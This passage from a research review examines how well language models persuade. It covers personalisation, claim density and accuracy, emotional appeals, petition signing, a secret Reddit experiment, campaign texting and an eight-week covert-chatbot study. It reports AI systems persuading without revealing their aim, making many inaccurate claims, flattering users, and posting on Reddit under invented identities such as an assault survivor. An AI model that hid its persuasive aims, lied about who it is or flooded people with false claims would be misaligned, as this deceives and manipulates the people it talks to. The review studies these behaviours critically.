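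The two instructions at the bottom, moral reframing and deep canvassing, ask the model to pay the most attention to the individual. They were the only two that did significantly worse overall than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that this result concerns how language models carry out these strategies. A human canvasser may do better, for example because people find a machine less empathetic.

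The researchers estimate that information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation, accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the versions they tested, and for 75% among models that companies such as OpenAI had trained themselves. At the rate of 0.3 points per claim given in the first section, personalisation adds about as much persuasion as one and a half extra claims.

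But that rate is only an association, because the researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims, and an instruction to give evidence may change a conversation in other ways. The third experiment also suggests diminishing returns, since the information instruction added about 17 claims and 2.81 points, or only 0.16 points per claim.

The kind of claim also seems to matter. Models that tried to show that other people agreed made 12 claims per conversation, almost as many as models that argued as if in a debate. But they were less persuasive than models with the basic instruction, which made about four. A statistic about how many people support a policy is checkable, but it may give the listener little reason to support the policy.

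In a 200-word message, a sentence about the reader's life or values takes the place of something else, and if it replaces a fact, the message may become less persuasive. That could be one reason Hackenburg and Margetts found that tailored messages did slightly worse than generic ones, although they did not test this explanation.

The most persuasive conversations also tended to be the least accurate. The researchers used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims and a version with web search to rate the accuracy of each one from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, these ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for counting a claim as accurate.

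With the information instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. It also made more claims, roughly 28 per conversation instead of 9. Multiplying these averages suggests about ten inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with two otherwise. Grok-3 was less accurate, at 45% with the information instruction and 73% with the others.

False claims may be a side effect of making many claims quickly, or they may themselves persuade. To find out, Hackenburg and colleagues told one Llama model to make up information. It became no more persuasive, but the test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In a second analysis, among versions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive either. So a campaign probably doesn't need false claims to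 persuade people, but one that optimises for persuasion and doesn't check its claims is likely to make many false ones.

### Why the results differ

**Ratings and opinions.** Much of the evidence for a large gain from tailoring comes from people's ratings of messages, which are a poor guide to whether opinions change, as the first section explained. Hölbling and colleagues warn that ratings can overstate real persuasion, partly because people give answers that seem socially desirable.

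Ratings can also miss an effect. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* collected ratings and donations from the same people. Participants read six short posts for cancer charities, some by GPT-4.5 and some by people, and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. In the second study, people rated GPT-4.5's personalised posts 4.93 and its generic posts 4.94 on a scale from 1 to 7. Yet when the researchers counted human and AI posts together, a personalised post received 13.7% of the bonus on average and a generic one 11.1%. That difference, about a quarter of a cent, was statistically significant.

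Tailoring can add less when the generic message is already good. In their second experiment, with 800 people, Meguellati and colleagues stopped matching advertisements to personality and instead used persuasion techniques meant to work on everybody, such as citing an authority or showing that many people agree. People chose the AI advertisements over the human ones 59.1% of the time, whereas the personality-matched AI advertisements had only tied with them. This is only a hint that models are better at writing for everybody than for a particular type of person, because the second experiment also added images and used different participants.

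Older experiments on matching often used weaker baselines, and the two-thirds figure from the debates comes from comparing a model with people. The experiments that found little effect from tailoring compared a tailored message with a generic one from the same model, which is the comparison a campaign would care about.

Messages can be tailored to a reader's personality, demographics or own reasons, which give the model very different information. A demographic profile shows what people like the reader tend to think, while the written explanation in the *Science* study gave the model the reader's actual argument. The model could answer that argument directly, yet the gain was still small. Argyle and colleagues suggest that some harder-to-obtain information might help more. Tappin and colleagues' work on targeting suggests that records of which messages have changed similar people's minds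 are one candidate.

**Conversation.** A chatbot without personal data still learns about the person it is talking to. If someone replies that a lower speed limit would make them late for work, the chatbot can respond to that, whether or not it knows their age and party. The 0.43 points therefore measure the benefit of having information before the conversation starts, not the benefit of adapting during it, which both versions of the chatbot could do. A model writing a single message can't learn about the reader as it goes, so advance information might be worth more there. Experiments with single messages have not found this, but they were much less precise.

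The studies also disagree about whether a conversation persuades more than a single message. In the *Science* study, talking to GPT-4o moved opinion by 2.94 points more than reading a message from it. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversation, although they could easily have detected a difference of that size. Their conversations lasted a few minutes at most, compared with an average of nine in the *Science* study, and they used an older model. Either difference could explain the disagreement. The value of personalisation may likewise vary between settings more than the narrow interval around 0.43 suggests.

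When the true gain is small, experiments with a few hundred people will, by chance, sometimes show a large gain and sometimes none. For example, the two donation studies used the same GPT-4.5 posts. The personalised posts raised no more money than the generic ones in the first study (P = 0.765) and raised more in the second, though the difference fell just short of significance (P = 0.059).

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* suggests that personalisation worked better in the second study because its human writers addressed people like themselves, whereas those in the first had to write for many different groups. That is plausible for the human posts, but it cannot explain why people responded differently to identical AI posts. That difference seems more likely to be due to chance, or perhaps to the AI posts competing with different human posts for the same ten cents.

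On balance, the results conflict less than their headlines suggest. The experiments by Hackenburg and Margetts and by Argyle and colleagues are compatible with a gain of 0.43 points. The larger advantages come mostly from ratings or from comparisons with human persuaders, and neither measures how much more a tailored AI message changes opinion than a generic one does.

### The cost of a wrong profile

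The donation studies also tested the effect of extreme errors in the personal data. The researchers sorted participants by age, gender, politics and religion, and also showed them posts written for someone who differed on all four. For example, an older, religious, right-wing man would see a post aimed at a young, non-religious, left-wing woman.

In the second study, people rated GPT-4.5's wrongly personalised posts lower than its generic ones, at 4.55 on average against 4.94. On a scale where a dislike counts as −1 and a like as +1, the posts scored 0.46 and 0.65 respectively. The first study found similar penalties. Posts by human writers received no significant penalty in either study, possibly because people tailor less heavily than GPT-4.5 does. If so, a model that is better at tailoring would also receive a larger penalty when its data are wrong.

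The effect on donations was less clear. GPT-4.5's wrongly personalised posts did not raise significantly less money than its generic ones in either study (P = 0.446 and P = 0.893). The studies' evidence that errors backfire therefore mainly concerns people's reactions to a post, much less their behaviour. The best evidence that mis-tailoring makes messages worse at changing opinions is still Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, where mis-tailored messages moved opinions about 3.1 points less than generic ones.

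A real database would usually get one or two details wrong rather than all of them. Suppose a typical error loses the sender a quarter of those 3.1 points, or about 0.78. A sender who gains 0.43 points from a correct profile would then break even when 64% of profiles are correct, instead of the 88% calculated in the first section. Many campaigns could reach that accuracy. But the lower threshold doesn't apply to a sender who tailors by party alone, such as one who matches a message's emotional tone to the reader's party, because a wrong guess about party makes the whole profile wrong.

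### Whether small gains add up

Hackenburg and colleagues, like many others, argue that even a small effect like 0.43 points matters when it reaches millions of people. This argument has some force, because adding a few facts about a person to a prompt costs almost nothing. Judging how much force it has requires converting points on a scale into votes.

If everybody moved up by exactly 0.43 points, only people who started between 49.57 and 50 would cross the midpoint. So, as with the five-point shift in the first section, a gain of 0.43 points does not mean that 0.43% of voters change sides.

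The number of people in that narrow band depends on the issue:

- If opinions were spread evenly from 0 to 100, 1% of people would be found in each one-point interval, and 0.43% would cross. The two numbers match here, but only by coincidence.
- If opinions followed a bell curve centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 25, about 1.6% of people would be in each interval near the middle, and 0.69% would cross.
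- If the public were polarised, with only 0.4% of people in each interval near the middle, 0.17% would cross.

In Chen and colleagues' chatbot experiment on college tuition, the index of support rose by the equivalent of about 9 points out of 100. The share of people in favour rose by about 13 percentage points, or about 1.4 percentage points for each point on the index. As a rough check, a gain of 0.43 points at this rate would move about 0.6% of people to the other side of the issue.

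Suppose that a campaign contacts 10 million voters and that 1% of them agree to a nine-minute conversation with its chatbot. In the *Science* study, about 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month, and the gain from personalisation may fade at the same rate. Suppose also that one in ten of the people whose minds stay changed vote differently as a result. The 1% and the one in ten are guesses.

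| Step | Extra from personalisation | Conversation without personal data |
|---|---|---|
| People who have the conversation | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Change sides on the issue | 600 | 11,900 |
| Are still on the new side a month later | 240 | 4,760 |
| Vote differently | 24 | 476 |

Personalisation adds 24 votes from 10 million contacts, or 2,400 if all 10 million people have the conversation. Elections are occasionally that close. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. A gain of 0.43 points could therefore matter, but only if the race were exceptionally close or implausibly many people had the conversation. An opponent with the same tools could also cancel much of the advantage.

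The ratio between the two columns is more reliable than the numbers in them. Changing the guesses about reach, fading or voting changes both columns by the same factor, so the conversation always gains about 20 times as many votes as the personalisation. The campaign could gain the same 24 votes by persuading 1.05% of people, instead of 1%, to talk to its chatbot. People worried about AI persuasion at scale therefore have more reason to worry about persuasive chatbots in general than about the personal data they use.

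Inaccurate claims add up faster. The average persuasive conversation in the *Science* study contained 5.6 checkable claims, about 16% of them inaccurate, or some 90,000 inaccurate claims over 100,000 conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that if a campaign combined the most persuasive model, instructions, training and personalisation, the effect on opinion would rise from 9.4 to 15.9 points. Each conversation would then contain 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, so the same 100,000 people would hear about 675,000 inaccurate claims.

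## Emotional appeals against facts, in attitudes and in action

None of the eight instructions in the *Science* study was to arouse emotion. The closest was the instruction to tell stories, which made no overall difference. The study also measured only opinions, and emotion may matter more when the aim is to get people to act. A voter who already thinks Mill Road is dangerous doesn't need another crash statistic, but may need a push to go and vote. Political scientists use the term "mobilisation" for getting people who already agree to act.

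### Eight ways to ask for a signature

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested whether chatbots could get 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. The petitions came from established organisations and covered subjects such as nuclear war, facial recognition, voting reform and the treatment of mother pigs. Participants first rated their support for one petition. Most then talked for about seven minutes to a model such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing that aim. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic such as recycling.

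Afterwards, everyone could sign. The researchers counted a signature only if the person entered a full name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation and clicked the final button. Signing therefore required a small but real commitment, unlike moving a slider on a survey.

The conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. The experiments used different instructions and partly different models and petitions, so the larger effect in the second is not evidence of a trend. In the first experiment, the conversations also led people to give about 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation, and made them 11.3 points more likely to leave a donation with it when they could switch to another charity.

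Skilful persuasion may not explain all of this effect. The control group rated the petition and then heard nothing more about it until they were given the chance to sign, while the others spent seven minutes discussing it with a model that urged them to sign. No group only read a short appeal, so the experiments cannot show how much a conversation adds to a plain request.

The second experiment compared eight strategies, with about 1,000 people for each.

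| Strategy | What the model tried to do | Rise in signing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All combined | Choose freely among the other seven | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to a pledge, step by step | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid images and talk of injustice | 16.2 to 20.6 |
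| Anticipated regret | Get the person to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Impact of actions | Show how one person's action leads to measurable results | 16.2 to 20.6 |
| Facts about the issue | Give evidence and expert findings about the problem | 16.2 |

The ranges come from the order of the strategies, which puts the two emotional ones between commitment escalation and facts about the issue. Since all eight strategies averaged 19.7 points, the four with ranges must have averaged about 19.

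A model that tried to arouse emotion got many more signatures than a neutral chat, but so did every other model. The difference between two groups of this size has a margin of error of around 4 points, so even if emotional activation were at the top of its range, its lead over the facts would be hard to tell from chance. The 7.5-point gap between the combined strategy and the facts is much clearer.

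Weak instructions probably don't explain why emotional appeals didn't stand out. After the conversation, participants rated how strongly they had experienced the intended effect of each strategy, and they generally gave the highest rating to the effect of the strategy their model had been instructed to use. Those who talked to the emotional model did report an emotional response.

This experiment used emotional appeals but did not tailor them to each participant. Everyone in the emotional group talked to a model with the same instructions, whatever their politics or mood. The model may have adjusted its tone to people's replies, but nobody varied or measured this.

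### Why the facts changed minds but won fewer signatures

The strategy that produced the fewest signatures was among the best at changing opinions. The first experiment showed the same contrast. An instruction to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, while a random mixture of other persuasive instructions raised it by 0.07. Yet the factual instruction raised signing by 12 points and the mixture by 13.

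How much people said they had learned also predicted the chatbot's effect on support, but not its effect on signing. Across the versions of the chatbot in each of the two experiments, learning correlated with the effect on support at 0.87 and 0.85, and with the effect on signing at −0.15 and −0.16.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between a version's effect on support and its effect on signing either (0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second). These correlations are weak evidence, because they rest on only 15 and 8 versions. The rough 95% intervals run from −0.47 to 0.55 and from −0.60 to 0.79, so the experiments could easily have missed a moderate relationship, especially as the strategies differed so little in their effect on signing. The results for the factual instructions are more convincing, because they involve thousands of people and the same instruction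 in both experiments.

Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mainly among those who had. In an exploratory analysis of the first experiment, the researchers counted people as prior supporters if they had rated their agreement above 5 out of 7.

This could happen if, for example, people sign a petition only when their support is at least 6 out of 7. Someone who moves from 2 to 4 raises the average effect on opinion but still won't sign. Someone who started at 6 may sign because a chatbot has just asked them to and the form is on the screen, which adds a signature even if their opinion hasn't changed. Supporters also have less room to move up the scale, although a further check indicated that this limit does not explain the pattern.

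Emotional tailoring that uses a partisan tone may be most useful for addressing one's own side. The role-play experiment found no average benefit for opinions, but it could not show whether a message that sounds like a fellow Democrat makes Democrats more likely to vote or donate. Brader's campaign advertisements suggest that it might, since the enthusiastic version made viewers more willing to vote.

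The petition experiments suggest that the benefit of emotional tailoring would be modest. The best strategy gained 4 points over the average one, while having any conversation gained about 20. If talking about injustice and helping with planning win similar numbers of signatures, adjusting the kind of anger or hope in the message probably can't add much. This is an inference, because nobody in these experiments received a message with an emotional tone chosen for their side.

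Knowing a person's politics may be more useful for deciding whom to contact than for tailoring the message. Suppose a reminder to vote raises turnout by 5 percentage points among those who get it, whatever their politics, and the Mill Road campaign reminds 1,000 people. If it picks them at random from an evenly divided town, it adds 25 votes for the measure and 25 against. If it picks likely supporters and is right 80% of the time, it adds 40 for and 10 against. That is a net gain of 30 votes from an untailored message, even though 80% accuracy was too low to make tailoring worthwhile in the first section's rough calculation.

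Emotion could also help a campaign by spreading its message. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* reports research in which outrage helped petitions circulate but did not always lead people to sign them. An angry tone may therefore help mostly by getting more people to see the petition, which could matter more to a campaign than a small increase in the share of readers who sign.

### Emotional style in charity appeals, quizzes and spoken debates

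Few experiments vary emotional style directly. *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) is one that does. In it, GPT-4o asked 360 people to support an invented wildlife charity. Half of them met an emotional chatbot that told personal stories full of grief or joy, and half met a rational one that cited statistics. The researchers also varied whether the chatbot was optimistic or pessimistic and whether it sounded authoritative or hesitant, making eight combinations. After three minutes, participants decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

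Emotional and rational chatbots raised similar amounts in donations. Pessimistic chatbots raised slightly more than optimistic ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, but the difference was borderline significant (P = 0.05) and accounted for about 1% of the variation in donations. People who talked to a pessimistic chatbot gave no less, even though they felt worse, trusted it less and thought it less competent.

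The researchers assigned the style at random, so they did not match emotion to the reader. They also did not separate emotion from the facts, since the rational chatbots argued from numbers and the emotional ones from stories. In a preliminary test with 193 other people, fewer than half of those who talked to a pessimistic, rational chatbot recognised it as rational, perhaps because people hear gloom as emotion. The contrast between emotional and rational was therefore blurred in the pessimistic half of the design. With about 180 people on each side of the comparison, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference.

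Another approach is to measure the emotion in messages afterwards. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid people for correct answers on a ten-question quiz. As they answered, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for succeeding argued for the right or the wrong option. Participants chose the option their partner supported 67.5% of the time when the partner was Claude, compared with 59.9% when it was a person.

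To find out why, the researchers scored several features of the wording, including how positive or negative it was. Positive wording was associated with more persuasion after they controlled for the other features (P = 0.005). But Claude was no more positive than the human persuaders, so emotional wording could not explain its advantage. This does not show that emotion has no effect. The measure also groups anger, fear and sadness together as "negative", so it misses most of what distinguishes one partisan style from another. The experiment did not match emotion to the reader, and people have less reason to be emotional when answering a trivia question than when thinking about immigration.

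Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude's confident wording is part of the explanation, since it used more words such as "completely" and "definitely". That doesn't seem to hold generally. DeepSeek v3, the model in their follow-up study, used such words even more often and was less persuasive than Claude. In the comparison with expert humans described in the first section, AI systems used fewer such words than people did and were still more persuasive.

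Flattery also appeals to feelings. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied it in spoken conversations between British participants and GPT-4o about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The experiment had 616 participants, including a control group that only recorded their views. The researchers told the model to defend one side, told it to defend the other, or gave it no instruction about which side to take. They did not tell it to persuade anyone.

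The model moved opinion by 0.96 points on a scale from 0 to 10 when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, and by 0.38 points when it argued the reverse. The researchers then used another model, whose coding they checked against human judgements, to detect sycophancy, meaning praise, softening and evasion that leave the user's view effectively unchallenged. Sycophantic conversations changed opinions no more than others did, but people who had them felt that the model agreed with them more, enjoyed the conversation more and rated the model as more persuasive.

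This is weak evidence that flattery doesn't persuade. Between 87% and 98% of the conversations were sycophantic, depending on the side the model took, which left few others for comparison. The estimate allows for an effect of about half a point in either direction, roughly half as large as the biggest shift in the study. The researchers also observed flattery rather than assigning it, so the model may have flattered most when it was losing the argument. Sycophancy is a kind of matching, but it matches the user's opinion, and the study did not test whether the model's emotional tone resembled the user's.

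The model argued better on the side where it was more persuasive. When it defended the view that feminism had not gone far enough, it addressed the participant's own reasons in 85% of conversations and gave evidence in 98%. On the other side, it addressed their reasons in only 52%, gave evidence in 88%, and hedged or changed the subject more often. Good arguments for the first view may have been easier to find. Still, the model's persuasiveness varied with how well it argued, not with how much it flattered participants. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, similarly concluded that their models persuaded voters with relevant facts and evidence, not with sophisticated psychological techniques.

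### Adapting to a reader's hidden bodily signals

Unlike the charity, quiz and voice studies, *Sensed but Not Told* tried to fit the model's emotional tone to the state of the person it was talking to. The 24 participants wore a virtual reality headset with sensors for heart rate and pupil size, and each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held. In two of the conversations, the model received the sensor readings, with instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone without mentioning the signals. Participants learned about this only halfway through the session.

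Before they knew, people rated the model 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. Over the whole session, people's opinions shifted an additional 0.57 points towards the model's position on a seven-point scale when it had the signals. People moved towards the model in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and in 12 of 46 without them.

A shift of 0.57 points equals about 9.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, more than 20 times what personalisation added in the *Science* study. The 95% interval runs from about 1 to 18 points. With so few participants, the estimate is probably too high, but it would have to be far smaller to match the rest of the evidence.

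Even if the effect is real, it may not come from matching replies to people's feelings. One model received both the signals and extra instructions about tone, while the other received neither. In a preliminary test, judges who compared the replies noticed emotional adaptation in nearly all cases when a model had both the signals and the instructions, in 15% with the instructions alone and in 3% with the signals alone. The combination clearly changed what the model wrote, but this doesn't show that the model identified anyone's feelings correctly, because a heart can speed up from anger, interest or the effort of talking. A good test would give the model another person's signals. If it persuaded just as well, the effect would come from the change of tone rather than from matching.

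A more mundane possibility is that the model in the headset study became more persuasive because it asked less and argued more. With the signals, 68% of its replies contained a question, compared with 92% without them. In the *Science* study, drawing out people's views before arguing was the least persuasive strategy.

After people learned about the sensing, the difference in rated persuasiveness fell from 1.42 points to a statistically insignificant 0.33. The effect on opinions did not detectably change. But these conversations always came in the second half of the session, when people might have been tired or used to the model, so the order could account for the lower ratings.

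This experiment is the closest anyone in this group has come to the mood matching that worked in DeSteno and colleagues' tax experiment, but it concerns a momentary state rather than a party's typical tone. A positive result would support adapting to the reader's state, and might even count against addressing every Republican in the same angry tone.

### Speed and quantity as a rival explanation

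AI systems may outdo experienced human persuaders because they write more text, rather than because of emotional skill. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this explanation in their comparison of AI systems with expert humans. Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI systems wrote 294 words in less than a second. The researchers therefore added a version of the AI that had to write at about the debaters' length and speed.

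Slowing the AI down erased its advantage. The unrestricted AI persuaded 4.1 points better than debaters who had spent eight hours training with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. The slowed-down AI tied with them (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The training had not made the debaters significantly more persuasive, although it led them to write more and make more factual claims.

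Shorter replies leave less room for everything, including stories and sympathy, so this result alone does not show that facts made the difference. Participants' ratings give some weak evidence that they did. When the AI had to write briefly and slowly, people's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their enjoyment and their sense that the AI understood them fell by only 6 or 7 points. The number of checkable claims also fell, from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the human and AI groups in these experiments, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion very well.

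The number of claims doesn't fully predict persuasiveness, however. The trained debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they persuaded as well as the slowed-down AI, which made 12. After adjusting for the number of claims, people were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI, though this difference could be due to chance (P = 0.07). People may choose better arguments, or they may have some personal quality that makes up for having fewer, but the experiment doesn't show which.

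That quality does not seem to come from favouring stories over facts. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and careful listening than on information. These conversations were no more persuasive than those based mainly on information. The persuaders chose their own approach, so the comparison was not randomised, and skilled storytellers may have faced harder audiences. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that human warmth is a powerful tool that machines fail to imitate.

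Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the AI's advantage extends to action. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers each tried to get people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and Claude raised an extra 21.3 pence. The researchers had told Claude to give concrete facts about what donations achieve.

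Facts about a problem and facts about what one person can do about it serve different purposes, which may explain why this seems to conflict with the petition experiments, where facts about the issue won the fewest signatures. The Mill Road voter learns from a crash statistic that there is a problem, while "the last vote in this town was decided by nine people" is a reason to turn up. This explanation is tentative, because facts about impact ranked only in the middle for petitions, and the donation study tested no other AI strategy.

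The contrast between emotion and facts also looks less sharp in the donation study. People rated Claude higher than the canvassers for empathy and for arousing emotion, although its instructions were about information. They may have done so partly because they found Claude convincing overall. But a concrete fact about what a donation does for a child can be moving, and a campaign that wants an emotional response may get one from well-chosen facts without adopting a partisan tone.

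Both kinds of effect faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People from the donation study received a new £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable influence on how much of it they gave. The decay matters less for a petition, because the campaign collects the signature on the spot. A vote may come weeks after the conversation, so a 20-point rise in signatures probably overstates how much the same seven-minute conversation would raise turnout.

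## Tailored persuasion in campaigns, forums and everyday chatbots

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers paid people to read a message or talk to a chatbot. Outside paid studies, a sender first has to learn something about its readers and then get their attention. The evidence from campaigns, forums and everyday chatbots is patchier, and none of it isolates emotional tone, but it gives some idea of how hard both steps are.

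### The secret experiment on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, which has 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They can award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind, which gives researchers a convenient measure of persuasion.

From November 2024 to March 2025, a University of Zurich team used dozens of accounts to post AI-written comments on Reddit's r/changemyview without telling anyone, as Willison describes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The accounts made more than 1,700 comments, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*.

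The team's draft paper describes three kinds of comment. Generic comments responded only to the post. For personalised comments, Vice's *AI chatbots secretly ran a mind control experiment on Reddit* reports that a separate bot scanned the poster's profile and guessed attributes such as age, gender and politics. The remaining comments came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas, so it imitated what usually worked on the forum.

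According to the draft, about 18% of the personalised comments earned a delta, compared with 17% of the generic ones, 9% of the imitative ones and 3% of comments by people. The AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate, but personalisation added only about one percentage point over the generic comments. If the team divided 1,700 comments evenly between the three kinds, that difference has a margin of error of more than 4 points, so the true difference could easily be zero.

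The comments imitating the style that had succeeded on the forum were the least persuasive. This is weak evidence against the idea that sounding like an audience helps to persuade it, although the extra training may have made the model worse at arguing.

The comparison with people is also less reliable than it looks, because human comments on a forum include jokes and one-line replies that a careful human persuader would not write. The AI accounts also lied about who they were. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter among the invented identities. An honest chatbot could not offer a survivor's account of an assault as evidence, so users may have awarded some of the deltas because of the lie rather than the argument. People who post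 on r/changemyview have also asked others to change their minds, whereas hardly anyone who gets a text from a campaign has asked for that.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the study only after finishing it. In an email quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, they apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but said the subject was important enough to justify it. They had read each comment before posting it to keep out harmful or unethical content, but evidently did not consider the false identities harmful or unethical.

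The university at first stood by its approval of the study and gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university later said the results would not be published and that it was investigating. Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action.

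According to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, the moderators pointed out that they had helped more than a dozen research teams and that OpenAI had studied persuasion with an offline archive of the forum. An archive is safer, but it can't show whether a live reader would have changed their mind. A better compromise would be to ask posters in advance whether they would accept some AI replies, without saying which ones. That would lose some realism, but researchers could publish the results and others could check them. The most realistic test of AI personalisation so far is an unpublished draft, and its main finding about personalisation is that it made almost no difference.

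### Campaign texting in the 2026 midterms

In the 2026 US midterm elections, a growing number of campaigns used language models to text with voters. A person usually writes the first message and the model takes over if the voter replies, the Republican strategist Eric Wilson explains in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms* (2026). One vendor, Convos, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and by July 2026 had signed up roughly half of the 100 or more it wanted for the midterms. The total number of campaigns is hard to establish because, vendors say, clients prefer not to disclose that they use the technology.

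Republicans adopted the technology faster than Democrats. Wilson thinks the arguments over AI's environmental footprint and its effect on workers put Democrats off. Some Democrats used it anyway, including Ace Parsi, who was running for the House in West Virginia. Parsi had drafted a proposal to block data centres that local people didn't want, and he described himself as "personally pretty against AI" in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). But his campaign used chatbots to text voters because they could make more people feel that someone was listening.

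The personalisation that vendors describe is mostly a matter of answering the voter's latest question. Someone who asks about police reform gets the campaign's approved material on police reform, in their own language and within about 30 seconds. The models also record what each voter cares about, and campaigns use this in later messages.

Vendors train the models to sound like the candidate, so a Democrat and a Republican who text the same campaign get replies in much the same voice, rather than in the emotional register of their own party. Campaigns could easily add partisan tailoring, since they usually know the party of the people they text. They may have done so without announcing it, but none of the vendors NPR interviewed offered it as a selling point.

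Whether recipients knew they were talking to a machine depended partly on where they lived. North Dakota and California required campaigns to disclose this in the first message. Josh Justice, whose company Peerly runs texting by human volunteers, told NPR that campaigns should always do so immediately, but that a disclaimer would defeat the purpose of a personal conversation. Voters may also think less of a campaign for using AI. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), people in the United States and Britain imagined a campaigner or a chatbot contacting them about an issue. The study reports one penalty for using AI and another for trying to persuade.

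Vendors mostly cite reply rates as evidence that the texts work. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR that 5 to 10% of people reply, and that 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. But Santalucia also said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. These figures are consistent only if many voters received several texts or the firm counts only the longer exchanges as conversations. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign in which 1.7% of voters replied.

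These numbers don't measure whether anyone changed their mind, and some of the replies were presumably requests to stop the texts. A campaign could test fairly cheaply whether its texts work by sending them to a random half of its list, then surveying both halves and checking public records to see who voted.

Tadepalli argues that the election is evidence that AI persuasion does not work outside the laboratory. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans. If those advertisements had changed many minds, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

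This argument is weaker than it looks, because polls can miss by several points for many reasons. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* puts the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, which is too small to detect within a four-point polling error. An AI-generated advertisement may also be an ordinary advertisement that cost less to make. The result is evidence against an enormous effect, but no single-message experiment predicted one.

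### Eight weeks with a covert chatbot

The difficulty of finding readers limits campaign texting. A chatbot that people already use every day has their attention, so it could avoid this problem if it quietly argued for one side.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion by chatbots in a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 people. One group spent eight weeks with a custom chatbot that argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. Another group used an unmodified chatbot. The rest used the unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

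Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. If the standard deviation were 25 points, they would be about 0.9 and 9 points on a 0-to-100 scale. The open conversation's effect is close to that of a conversation in the *Science* study, so there is no sign that these people were unusually hard to persuade.

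The covert effect may well be zero. If the three groups were the same size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations, or somewhat less if the researchers adjusted for people's earlier opinions. Even an effect at the top of that range would be only a third the size of the open conversation's.

The small average effect of covert persuasion could mean that few people brought up the policy or that the chatbot barely moved those who did. If one person in ten brought it up, the hidden arguments could have moved those people by 0.34 standard deviations, almost as much as the open conversation. The first explanation seems more likely, since most people rarely ask a chatbot about economic policy. Some of the effect may also have faded, because an argument from the second week had six weeks to wear off.

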